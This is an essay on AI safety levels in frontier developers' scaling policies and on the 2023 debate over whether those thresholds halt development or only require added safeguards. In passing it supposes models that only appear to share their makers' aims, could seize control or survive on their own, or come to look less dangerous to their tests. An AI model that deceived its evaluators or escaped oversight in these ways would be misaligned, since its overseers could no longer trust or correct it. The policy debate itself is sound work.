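# Whether graduated AI safety levels turn stopping points into upgrade points

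## What AI safety levels are and what happens when a model crosses one

AI safety levels are tiers in the written policies some AI developers use to handle dangerous models. Each tier pairs a degree of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, with the protections a developer must have before it trains or releases a model that capable. Higher tiers require stronger protections. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of this kind. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the policy research institute GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

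Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), first published in September 2023, numbers its tiers and calls them AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which dates from December 2023, has two capability levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also sets separate thresholds for each field.

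These policies apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A developer makes one by training a very large neural network on text, code and other data, which produces a file of numbers called weights. The developer doesn't choose the model's abilities one by one, so it has to test for them afterwards. Anyone who copies the file has the model without the restrictions the developer placed around it.

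The tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. For biology, OpenAI tests a model's knowledge of each of five stages in making a biological threat, from first idea to release, including how to fix laboratory procedures that go wrong. It also checks whether the model can use tools to help with the work, such as by ordering materials online. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what it could do for someone who had bypassed the refusals. OpenAI still treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, because people keep finding ways to get better performance from a model after its release.

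A capability threshold is a specified ability that moves a model up a level. In Anthropic's 2025 policy, one such threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy's example of a basic background is an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic requires ASL-3 safeguards for models that cross this threshold. These include a deployment standard to address misuse by people with access to the model, and a security standard to address theft of its weights by criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and similar groups. The security standard does not cover theft by a state programme that specifically targets Anthropic. The company expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10% of its employees.

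The result is an if-then rule. If a model can do X, or the developer cannot rule out that it can, the developer must have Y in place before continuing.

### The 2023 proposal and the laboratory analogy

The general scheme comes from *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published by ARC Evals, a non-profit that tests AI models and is now called METR. *Responsible Scaling Policies* credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the thinking. Anthropic published its own policy a week earlier, on 19 September 2023 according to its *Responsible Capability Scaling*. But Anthropic acknowledges METR's framework as its model, and METR had been consulting with several parties before it published.

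A responsible scaling policy, as METR defined it, specifies what level of capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue "until protective measures improve". A good policy would name the capabilities that mark the limit, the protections needed, the tests that give early warning, and a way for outsiders to check whether the company is following it. It would also state in advance whether the company is prepared to pause if a model passes the limit and the protections cannot catch up quickly.

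This approach was appealing because people who disagreed about the size of the danger could agree to the same rule. People who wanted a moratorium would get a halt if dangerous capabilities appeared, and people who thought the worry was premature would see development continue otherwise. As METR said, this depended on evaluations accurate enough to determine whether a model had those capabilities.

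METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. A developer whose model could help someone make one would need to prevent any user, inside or outside the company, from getting that help, and to prevent anyone from stealing the weights. If it could not prevent misuse, it would have to refrain from deploying the model, even internally. If it could not prevent theft, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and build no more models with that ability until its security was good enough. A developer that could do both could continue, which METR thought worth allowing because the same abilities would probably be useful in medicine.

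For capabilities that might cause human extinction, METR thought sufficient protection could require basic scientific advances on no predictable timetable, and it suggested that a policy might commit the developer to an indefinite pause. But the proposal also allowed for an escape clause, under which a developer might in some scenarios keep scaling if it judged its rivals' continued scaling unacceptably risky and had exhausted other means of preventing it. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities outright that what it was doing was no longer safe. In October 2023, after readers worried that the text would be taken as an argument against regulation or against an immediate worldwide pause, METR added a note saying that it did not mean RSPs as a replacement for regulation.

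Anthropic modelled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment in microbiology laboratories. Biosafety level 1 covers organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and ordinary good practice is enough. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed suits or at sealed cabinets. The explainer *What are Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)?* gives a 2018 language model and a program that only plays chess as examples of ASL-1, while ASL-2 covers systems that show early signs of dangerous capabilities.

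A biosafety level describes the conditions for doing dangerous work, so the analogy implies that the work can go ahead once those conditions are met. A laboratory that builds a level 4 suite has met the containment conditions for handling Ebola, but the level doesn't settle whether anyone should be doing that work. An AI developer also has to test a model to find out what it has made, whereas a laboratory usually knows beforehand which virus it has ordered.

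### From a test result to a decision

Anthropic's 2025 policy describes the steps at a threshold most clearly. The company first does a quick check of whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested in full. A model qualifies if its gain in the risky fields is equivalent to four times the training compute, or if six months of improvements from fine-tuning and other techniques have accumulated. A model that meets either condition gets the full assessment. Staff map out who might do harm with it and how, run the tests, try hard to bring out hidden ability, and forecast how much better the model is likely to perform by the next round.

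Anthropic's staff then have to show that the model is far enough below the threshold. If they can't, the company applies the higher safeguards as though the model had crossed it, even without proof that the model is dangerous. Adding safeguards on this basis is called precautionary activation. Anthropic expected that it might spend a substantial period unable to show either that its models were close to a threshold or that they were far enough below it.

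That expectation looks sound. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but added that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. OpenAI had the same difficulty in August with an unreleased model called Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity and, while testing continued, paused any activity involving Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, concluded that the model met the Critical threshold.

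Next, the developer checks its safeguards. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its safeguards meet the standard. For misuse, the company has to show that it has several layers of defence, that it quickly fixes any gaps people find, and that it has done red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker. The red-teaming must show that people with realistic resources are "highly unlikely" to get dangerous help consistently. At the same time, the company checks that the model has not also crossed the next threshold.

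Anthropic did not specify how unlikely "highly unlikely" is, because the answer would depend on how good the monitoring was and how quickly the company could respond to a breach. OpenAI's test, whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, is no more exact. Any system of graduated levels therefore depends heavily on someone's judgement that the protections are good enough. At Anthropic in 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, made that judgement and had to share their decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight.

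Both companies therefore judge their own protections. Anthropic has since conceded in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which safety arguments are adequate.

Under the 2025 policy, if the safeguards are judged adequate, Anthropic may release the model and train more capable ones. If they are not, it may use quicker substitutes that give the same assurance, such as blocking all answers in one subject. Failing that, it must withdraw a released model or, where the problem is theft, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any comparable or stronger model until the security standard is met. The company thought the harsher measures would "rarely be necessary". When OpenAI's advisory group reviews a proposed release, it can recommend going ahead, ask for more evidence, or call for different conditions or better safeguards,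 but its listed options do not include abandoning the model.

### Continue, pause or stop

The possible outcomes differ widely. Suppose a company called Larch trains a model that can guide a biology graduate through growing and releasing a known pathogen. Larch's tests show this clearly, and nobody at the company disputes it. Larch's policy requires such a model to have a filter that blocks dangerous biology requests and weights that no single employee can copy.

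Suppose first that Larch built both last year. Its engineers switch them on, the red team fails to break them, and three weeks after the finding Larch releases the model and starts on its successor. For Larch, the threshold was an upgrade point, where the developer may continue once it has added safeguards.

Suppose the filter works, but 300 people can read the servers that store the weights. Larch has to stop training until the required safeguards are in place, which is called a conditional pause. Rebuilding its systems takes seven months, and its competitors release two models in the meantime. Larch then resumes training where it left off, without asking anyone's permission.

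In the last version, the policy changes to say that Larch will neither release nor further train a model with this ability unless a national regulator allows it. Larch still has its filter and locked-down servers, but they no longer qualify it to continue. This is a stopping point, meaning that work ends unless something other than the developer's own safeguards changes.

The first two outcomes came from the same rule. They differed because of how much work Larch had done beforehand, so a reader who has only the policy cannot tell which of the two will follow. The adequacy judgement can also turn one outcome into the other. If Larch's executives had decided that 300 people with access was secure enough, there would have been no seven-month delay, and from outside the result would have looked much like good preparation. A stopping point needs a different rule, and readers can check whether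 the policy's text contains one.

METR's indefinite pause is hard to place between the last two. It is by definition a conditional pause, because the developer's own progress could end it, but it would be hard to distinguish from a stop if the necessary science took decades. OpenAI's 2025 rule for Critical models is similarly hard to place, since it required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had itself specified adequate safeguards.

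A "pause" may stop only a model's release, while the company continues to train the model and use it internally. For a High model, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before external release. It requires the full safeguards during development only for a Critical model. Under Anthropic's 2025 rules, the company could resume training once it met the security standard, even if the protections against misuse were not ready.

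Developers still favor graduated safety levels. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that leading laboratories should have to show adequate safeguards before crossing each further capability threshold, as РБК-Україна reported in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. Critics say that such levels are based on the assumption that development will continue, and that they turn each new danger into a cue to add protection. Defenders say that the levels amount to a conditional pause that companies might actually adopt. The two sides disagree about which of the three outcomes the levels produce, both as written and when a real model reaches the threshold.

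## The argument that safety levels presume development will continue, and the replies

Critics made most of their case against safety levels in the autumn of 2023, within weeks of METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy. They wrote largely in posts and comments on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where people worried about AI catastrophe debate. Few people in these threads dismissed the danger, but they disagreed about whether a company with such a policy would ever have to stop development.

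Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Anthropic's policy would not make it stop. He wrote that some of its commitments were costly, but he couldn't picture the company wanting to continue and being unable to, because "they can just implement their checklist of security requirements and then go ahead". On his reading, every threshold was an upgrade point. A defender replied that this was intended, since a conditional pause gives a company a reason to start work on the standard early so that it never has to stop. A critic in the same exchange agreed with that description but thought it was misleading to talk of a pause when the standard was easy to meet. A prediction market at the time gave a 35% chance that Anthropic would pause for at least a month, which made the critic think the security commitment might have more substance than it seemed.

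The fullest statement of the conditional-pause defence is Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger disclosed that he was a research scientist at Anthropic, had helped to draft its policy, and had earlier spent three years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of extinction from AI. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has some condition in mind for ending it, and can campaign to have that condition written into the policy. Someone whom no condition would satisfy wants a stop, a position he sympathised with but thought unrealistic for the time being.

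The complaint that levels presume development will continue combines several claims, and a better policy would answer only some of them. Critics objected to the burden of proof, to the assumption that each danger has a safeguard, to developers judging their own protections, and to the effect on the campaign for a general pause.

### Who has to prove what

Simeon Campos, who had spent about ten months working on AI standards at European and international bodies, compared AI development to nuclear power in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023). Before running a nuclear plant, an operator has to show that a serious accident is very unlikely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires reactor designs to meet a theoretical core damage rate of one in 10,000 years. Utilities ask for one in 100,000, and the best plants in operation achieve about one in a million.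 An operator fails if it doesn't understand its plant well enough to show that the risk is acceptable. AI developers understand their models far less well than engineers understand reactors, so on this approach they should find it harder to claim safety.

Critics said that responsible scaling policies instead let a company continue until somebody finds a danger. One commenter feared that governments would copy this into law, so that developers could keep scaling until auditors had shown both clear signs of danger and inadequate safeguards. A second commenter, aaguirre, defended the open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, that had called for a pause earlier that year, and wanted developers to show an outside body that scaling was safe before they proceeded. The commenter also rejected the presumption that the pause would end "once" the right protections were in place,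 because it might be impossible to build them.

The case for proof in advance depends on how much harm is at stake. One advocate of a moratorium trusted nobody's intuition enough to put the existential risk from each tenfold increase in computing power below 1%. One per cent of the world's population is 80 million people, who do not know that anyone is taking this risk with their lives.

Paul Christiano, whose ideas METR had built on and whom Anthropic had consulted when it designed its tests, agreed that unknown dangers are a valid worry. But he didn't think critics could move the burden of proof "by fiat". He thought somebody has to persuade governments or developers that an unknown danger justifies stopping. In the meantime, in his view, a published policy replaces a vague promise to be safe with a specific plan that outsiders can criticize. He would have voted for a lower threshold than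 Anthropic's ASL-3, or for stricter protection on any system bigger than LLaMA, which Meta had released earlier that year.

The reader who had raised unknown dangers with Christiano still objected. If a developer solves every problem it knows about, it has in effect trained on the test. Its safeguards work on the problems their designers had in mind, but nobody learns how well they would work on others. The reader wondered whether researchers should keep some known problems secret, to see whether a developer's safeguards solved them anyway.

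The defender who had answered Habryka's point conceded that putting the burden on those who want to scale was safer and probably right, but added that, in practice, evidence of safety might come only from the scaling that the rule forbids. This is a serious problem for training, since nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet. It is a much smaller problem for release, because by then the developer has the model and can study it for as long as it likes.

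Graduated safety levels can put part of the burden of proof on the developer instead of leaving it all with the people who are worried, as precautionary activation does in Anthropic's 2025 rules. Hubinger wanted a much stricter version at the highest levels. He distinguished capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do something if it were trying, from safety evaluations, which test whether it would ever try. He thought developers could already test capability reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but did not yet know how to test what a model would try to do.

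Under this plan, tests of ability are enough while models are weak, because a model that cannot seize control is safe in that respect whatever its aims. Once a model might be able to seize control, the developer would have to understand its inner workings well enough to rule out, for instance, that it only appeared to share its makers' aims. A developer that could not do this would remain blocked and would have to move staff and money from scaling to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

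David Krueger strongly disagreed that anyone could test reliably even for ability. He said people keep finding new ways to get more out of a model, such as having it reason in steps before it answers, and that a model connected to tools and other software may do far more than the model alone. Hubinger conceded that he had put the claim too strongly, but still thought the problem manageable, partly because step-by-step reasoning didn't help much on most tasks. That reason is weaker now, because developers have since trained models to reason at length and got large gains from it. His other suggestion, which holds up better, was that a policy could set a threshold for a model's ability to correct its own errors and, past that point, allow the model's use only where the developer could test the whole system in advance.

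The objection about the burden of proof applies mainly to weak ladders of safety levels, but part of it applies to all of them. A ladder includes only the dangers that somebody thought of. Any other danger has no threshold, and nothing in the policy obliges the developer to show that the model is safe in that respect. A rule that required developers to show that a model is safe in general would cover such dangers, at least in theory. The most useful evidence would be a case in which a model did serious harm through an ability that its developer had judged to be below the threshold or had never tested for.

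### Whether every danger has a safeguard

People objected to the word "scaling" almost at once. James Payor wrote on Twitter that "AGI Scaling Policy" would be a more honest name (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of what people can). He took "responsible scaling policy" to imply that there was no reason simply to stop, and it looked to him like a deliberate attempt to make a coordinated stop harder. One of the two speakers in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a LessWrong dialogue, quoted Payor with approval. Campos complained that the name gives the result of the safety test before anyone has run it, and proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments" instead.

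Christiano conceded that the name might be wrong. He thought it reasonable to complain that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not being responsible. METR had defined "scaling" broadly, to include better tools, prompting and fine-tuning as well as bigger models, so a company that stopped scaling in this sense would have to stop improving the abilities of its existing models as well as delay training the next one.

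The sceptic in the LessWrong dialogue suggested the name "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. Companies would state the conditions under which they would stop and start again, and everyone else could criticise those conditions. The more favourable speaker agreed that this name better described what the policies were meant to be, but thought it left out the safeguards, which affect when a company needs to pause. The two names could describe the same rule, but they suggest different defaults, because a company with a conditional pause commitment has to explain why it is resuming, while one with a scaling policy has to explain only why it has stopped.

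Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seems to have thought of continuing as the default. Adam Scholl quoted him as saying in an interview that the plan "doesn't slow you down except where it's absolutely necessary". More cautious descriptions share this default. In a talk, *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Chris Painter, whom METR thanked for help with framing its 2023 proposal, described a series of "escalating capability redlines". In his description, a model that passes a redline should trigger requirements for more security or other safeguards, although a red line ordinarily means a limit that nobody is supposed to cross.

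The more serious worry is that some dangers may have no safeguard to add, and a change of name wouldn't address that. Campos noticed that Anthropic had already decided which protections would be sufficient for ASL-3 models while it was still working out how large the biological risk was. He asked what would happen if the risk turned out to be alarming, and whether any result would make the company stop for two years and throw out its ASL-3 rules. METR had illustrated its proposal with a graph on which protective measures stay ahead of dangerous capabilities, but had given no argument for the shape of the lines. Campos, like others he knew of, expected the risk to reach a level that nobody could manage in the foreseeable future.

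Another commenter worried that people under pressure for results would find it easier to fill a gap in a plan with something that looks like understanding than to admit that nobody knows. The commenter also worried that concrete proposals would draw attention to the dangers researchers already knew how to measure, at the expense of the rest.

Hubinger's answer was to leave the space empty on purpose. He wanted every policy to state that nobody yet knew what evidence could show that a model capable of takeover was safe, and to block such models until somebody did. He thought the best route to a complete stop was a responsible scaling policy with thresholds that were "essentially impossible to meet". The more favourable speaker in the dialogue thought it quite unlikely that anyone would produce good safety arguments from interpretability within five years, so a rule that required them would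 be close to a ban. METR had also allowed for an indefinite pause. So it is possible to write a ladder of safety levels without assuming that every danger has a safeguard.

Much depends on who defines the later safety levels, and when. Anthropic's first policy left most of ASL-4 for later, which the speakers in the dialogue called an IOU. The more favourable speaker gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 tests and some reasonably specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first. The sceptic roughly agreed but worried about the other 40%, in which the policy would have got people "off of Anthropic's back" and then never materialised. A critic elsewhere pointed out that Anthropic could meet its commitment by publishing a post that defined ASL-4 and named a new version of its existing alignment method.

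Anthropic did keep part of its promise. Hubinger, who now heads a team there that stress-tests its alignment work, later replied to a critic that the policy clearly specified two ASL-4 thresholds, one for biological and similar weapons and one for AI research, and that Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 against both before its release. But his reply concerned the thresholds, and the safeguards were the harder half of the promise. Comparing the safeguards a developer wrote down when it knew little with those it required when a model was close would show whether it had assumed that every danger has an answer. If the later requirements ask for evidence the developer doesn't have, it has taken seriously the possibility that a danger has no answer, but if they describe what it already does, the critics were right about that developer.

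### Developers as their own examiners

Campos's main objection was that nobody could tell whether a safeguard was good enough, because the policies set no limit on acceptable risk. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the world. Whether that means one chance in ten, in a hundred or in a thousand matters a great deal, and Campos doubted that Anthropic's staff could show it was below one in a thousand. METR had suggested a threshold at which a model could make most people with a life-sciences degree about as good at developing a biological weapon as a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could do this for only 10% of them, which nobody can answer without a stated limit on the risk.

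Campos wanted developers to start from such a limit, for example a 0.1% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity. They would then search systematically for ways harm could occur, estimate the likelihood and severity of each, and reduce them until the total risk was under the limit. They would also report the remaining risk to the people exposed to it. Developers would still run capability tests, mainly to monitor risks they had already identified. Campos thought the systematic search was essential because the worst accidents surprise the people in charge. He noted that the engineers at Chernobyl had not thought that accident possible.

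To check whether Anthropic's policy met its own aim, Campos proposed that an independent body choose a panel of forecasters and experts in AI and risk management. The panel would estimate, among other things, the yearly chance that China, Russia, North Korea, Saudi Arabia or Iran would steal an ASL-3 model, and the likely consequences. Campos also asked forecasters and safety researchers he knew for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. They put it at several percent, and in some cases as high as 5%. He gave neither names nor a method, so these numbers are weak evidence by themselves, but Anthropic's policy contained no estimate to compare them with.

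A numerical limit would also have problems. Estimates for a new technology would be partly guesswork, and a company can skew a percentage in its own favor as easily as it can call a risk "unlikely". Campos replied that the nuclear industry had also lacked data in the 1970s and had become more careful by making the estimates anyway. Another advantage of a number is that the public could object to it.

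He objected to METR's escape clause for the same reason. He called it the white knight clause because it lets a company take a dangerous step on the grounds that it is good and its rivals are bad. Campos argued that every company believes this of itself, and that it isn't a company's place to decide whether to increase the risk of catastrophe for everyone else. He was pleased that Anthropic had adopted only a weakened version, but he thought METR should not have offered the clause at all.

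Hubinger found the post frustrating. He agreed that the existing policies were insufficient, but said his disagreement with Campos was about something else. Christiano had himself said that Anthropic's tests were rough, that outsiders needed proper audits of its security, and that changes to the policy should have independent oversight as well as the board's approval. He nevertheless thought it well over 90% likely that the ASL-3 threshold would be triggered before an irreversible catastrophe. By Campos's standards, the remaining few per cent is enormous. Christiano estimated that a very good policy, well carried out, might cut the total risk tenfold, and he accepted that a pessimist would still put the remaining risk at 10% or more.

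In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, the more favourable speaker thought that developers could build reasonable tests for whether a model had reached ASL-3 or ASL-4, but both speakers agreed that it was much harder to test whether a company had done enough to continue. A company that must pass a test to continue will put a great deal of money and effort into passing, and the sceptic doubted that any existing safety benchmark would stay meaningful under "billions to trillions of dollars of economic pressure". Another commenter thought this would push models towards seeming less dangerous while they became more capable. If this is right, a developer using safety levels may detect the danger correctly and then be allowed to continue on poor evidence.

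These objections have hardly changed since. In October 2023 the UK government asked seven companies to set out their policies in nine areas of safety. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) found most of the requests sensible but noted that they didn't call for independent risk assessments. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* compared Anthropic's policy with the government's guidance and put verifiable risk thresholds among its top recommendations. After five companies had published frameworks, MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* concluded that they fell short of the basic expectations for risk assessment in mature fields, where the worst possible accident is far smaller than human extinction and the system being assessed can't interfere with the process. According to the newsletter article *AI companies are testing the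 limits of their own safety commitments*, the companies have asked the public to trust them to define the thresholds, measure the risks honestly and act on what they find.

This objection is the easiest to remedy within a ladder. A government or an independent body could set the thresholds and decide whether the safeguards meet them, and Anthropic has accepted that third parties would probably be better judges of safety arguments. aaguirre also wanted outsiders involved because a company that pauses until it believes things are safe is under the same competitive pressure during the pause as before it, which pushes it to resume as soon as it can. A refusal from an outside body would turn the threshold into a stopping point.

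Looking back later, the dialogue's more favourable speaker was more cynical. This speaker now thought that companies probably wouldn't pause on their own and were unlikely to commit in advance to tests that were hard to cheat. But they might agree to let a third party see all the evidence, including internal knowledge, and state publicly how large the risk was. Readers could then compare a developer's judgement of adequacy with an outsider's judgement of the same model and safeguards, which is the evidence this part of the argument needs. If the two nearly always agreed, it would matter less that developers assess themselves.

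### Whether levels crowd out a general pause

The last claim is about politics. Campos expected companies to promote a weak version of the policies to governments, arguing that a pause was unrealistic and bad for innovation. Policymakers would have trouble spotting the details that separate an ambitious policy from a misleading one, and the misleading one is attractive because it promises safety without slowing progress. In a comment on Hubinger's post, Akash Wasil objected to METR's placing supporters of a moratorium at one end of a spectrum, opposite people who thought it too early to worry about catastrophe at all. Wasil argued that a moratorium or a licensing system becomes a little less likely each time a respected group calls it unrealistic.

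A group campaigning for a halt went further and accused safety researchers of lying. It wrote that many of them believed a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, yet they were much more vocal about endorsing responsible scaling policies. The group called such public misstatements one of the biggest direct obstacles it had met in its work. The sceptic in the LessWrong dialogue said that most people in AI safety already worked for the companies building AGI, and feared that if critics didn't object at once, too many careers would soon depend on good relations with those companies for anyone to object later.

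Hubinger said that he did not oppose campaigning for a pause, and that he wanted governments to make scaling policies mandatory and stricter than the voluntary ones. But he thought "pause" was too vague a request for a company or a government to act on. He also thought companies would more readily promise to halt at some future level of danger than halt today, because people give up possible future gains more readily than money they are already making. He expected early successes to lead to bigger ones, just as American presidents tend to gain influence with Congress when they get a law passed. Once most companies had made the promise, a government could easily impose the same rule on the few that had not.

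Greg Colbourn found the charge of vagueness enraging. He wrote that "Stop building bigger AIs!" was a perfectly clear request, and that the details of when and how to restart could wait. He compared AI companies that didn't know how to respond with fossil fuel companies that claim not to know what they could do about climate change. He had a point, since Hubinger's own preferred policy didn't specify the conditions for restarting the most dangerous work. Colbourn said he could perhaps support a policy with impossible thresholds if the idea of responsible scaling proved hard to dislodge, though he thought AI had already passed the point at which development should stop.

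Christiano said that voluntary policies could not replace regulation, and that he would have had serious reservations about them if he had thought they made regulation harder. He said people who knew more about policy than he did broadly agreed that they would help, and in his experience they were discussed where the likely alternative was less action. He thought that a lasting, well-enforced global pause that also covered computing hardware would reduce the risk more than any scaling policy, but that it would have serious drawbacks and little political prospect. He was less sure about a pause on large training runs in the West alone, because chip production would continue during the pause, which might make progress faster once it ended, and some of the work would move to countries with looser rules.

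Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, wrote that if it were up to him alone, the world would pause immediately, and the pause, or a series of pauses with small advances in between, might last for decades. He put the risk that misaligned AI would end up running the world somewhere between 10 and 90% if companies developed it soon and on the current path. He disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

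Karnofsky thought a campaign for a full pause might well produce a partial one. Some countries might stop while others continued, or a ban might cover large training runs but not improvements to existing models. Progress could be extraordinarily fast once such a ban ended. He would probably have welcomed an American moratorium with broad public support, even without international enforcement, but would have opposed one based on executive orders that the next president was likely to cancel. Responsible scaling policies appealed to him, as they did to METR, because they might attract broad support, and he called them "a robustly good compromise". Campos replied that "robustly" was hard to defend given so much opposition, and that Karnofsky had compromised only with people more optimistic than himself.

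Karnofsky answered the fear of displacement by considering two cases. If there is strong political support for rules tougher than companies want, governments will treat the companies' policies as a minimum. If there isn't, including conditional pauses in industry standards is a considerable gain. On this argument, levels do little harm in either case. But the argument assumes that the policies don't affect the amount of political support, which Wasil disputed. If officials relax because companies appear to have a plan, the policies help create the weak support that makes conditional pauses look like a considerable gain.

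Commenters also disagreed about how much support for a pause there was to displace. One cited surveys in which a strongly enforced global pause had quite a lot of public support. Another doubted that this support would survive a pause long and thorough enough to work, since that would probably mean more or less dismantling Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, with heavy losses of jobs and share value. Hubinger thought his real disagreement with Campos was about timing. He expected governments to have many more chances to pass stronger rules as AI grew in economic importance, while Campos thought dangerous models might arrive before anyone could revise the first rules.

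Making the safety levels stricter wouldn't answer this objection. A stricter policy addresses many of the complaints about proof, safeguards and self-assessment, but it looks more like a reasonable alternative to a general pause, so it could displace one more effectively. The exception is a policy so strict that it amounts to a pause, which is what Hubinger hoped the last levels would do.

The record since 2023 fits both accounts. The laws that GovAI traced to companies' frameworks followed roughly the path from voluntary promise to regulation that Hubinger had described. In a later forum exchange, a defender of the approach wrote that efforts to slow AI down had gained little traction, while testing for dangerous capabilities and adding safeguards had changed what companies did and opened the way for much of the legislation that had passed. A critic could accept all of this and argue that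 efforts to slow AI down gained little traction because the companies' policies had displaced them. Deciding between the two explanations would require knowing whether legislators had seriously considered a halt, and whether they dropped it because the companies' own policies seemed to be enough.

Defenders of safety levels have also had to deal with Anthropic's change of mind. On 24 February 2026 the company issued a third version of its policy, which dropped a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Karnofsky, who in 2023 had hoped that such policies would build wide agreement on conditional pauses, argued for the change.

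## What the first frameworks said about stopping

The promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in 2026 goes back to the first version of its policy, and in 2023 Anthropic called it perhaps "the most notable aspect" of that document. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published their own frameworks over the next seventeen months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies signed a joint set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. All of these texts provide for halting work in some circumstances, but none sets a level at which the developer must stop regardless of its safeguards.

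### What would trigger a halt

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company, in bold type on the second page, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements. Like METR, Anthropic counted better algorithms as scaling.

That autumn a critic complained that the policy did not make clear under what conditions Anthropic would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it continue. A defender replied by quoting the clause, the definition of ASL-3 and the measures listed for it, and called such criticism lazy.

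The defender was right about ASL-3. Anthropic had written down what would happen when a test gave a warning. If the security measures for the next level were ready, staff would switch them on and continue training. Otherwise, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, staff would write a better test and amend the policy before continuing. If the model really was close to the next level, Anthropic would keep training paused until it had defined that level and put its security measures in place.

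The critic still had a point, and the defender conceded part of it later in the same exchange. The policy did not yet contain any non-security conditions for halting training. Once Anthropic had secured its servers, nothing it learned about an ASL-3 model's behaviour would have kept training paused, except warning signs for ASL-4.

Anthropic meant the pause to come before a model was dangerous. It aimed to set its tests to trigger when a model had a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. Effective compute counts better training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic also promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model narrowly fails to trigger a test, the danger threshold is just over six times its current effective compute. The next test comes at four times, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 in which to halt.

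If training overshot the threshold anyway, staff would lock down the weights at once, and the chief executive, the head of information security and others would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic would then hold a post-mortem and revise its policy, after which work could continue even if the model had been deleted.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four fields: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. OpenAI scored each model without safeguards, using versions tuned for misuse, and again with safeguards. It would release only models that scored medium or below with safeguards, and would develop further only those that scored high or below.

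A forecast was enough to trigger either rule. If OpenAI expected a model to pose critical risk without safeguards, it had to have sufficient safeguards in place by the time the model reached that level, so the halt could begin before the dangerous model existed. For critical models, OpenAI also required "dependable evidence" that the model would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to. Anthropic had no equivalent requirement for ASL-3. OpenAI rewrote its rule for critical models in April 2025.

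Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* gave the company more choice about whether to stop. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) announced it on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*. The framework set seven capability thresholds in four fields. If a model set off a warning before the protections were ready, the company would put further deployment or development on hold, "or implement additional protocols". The framework's example of an additional protocol was a more precise test.

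There is a reasonable case for this alternative. A warning test triggers early by design, and a finer test might show that the model is still some distance from the threshold. Google DeepMind also intended both options to ensure that no model reached a threshold without appropriate security. Read strictly, that purpose leaves the hold as the only option once the finer test shows that the model has reached the threshold. But the schedule allowed little time for finer tests. The company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute, with a warning at least sixfold ahead of the threshold. In the worst case, a model could narrowly miss the warning at one test and be at the threshold by the next. The title of a review on the Effective Altruism Forum, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, is a fair description of the halt clause.

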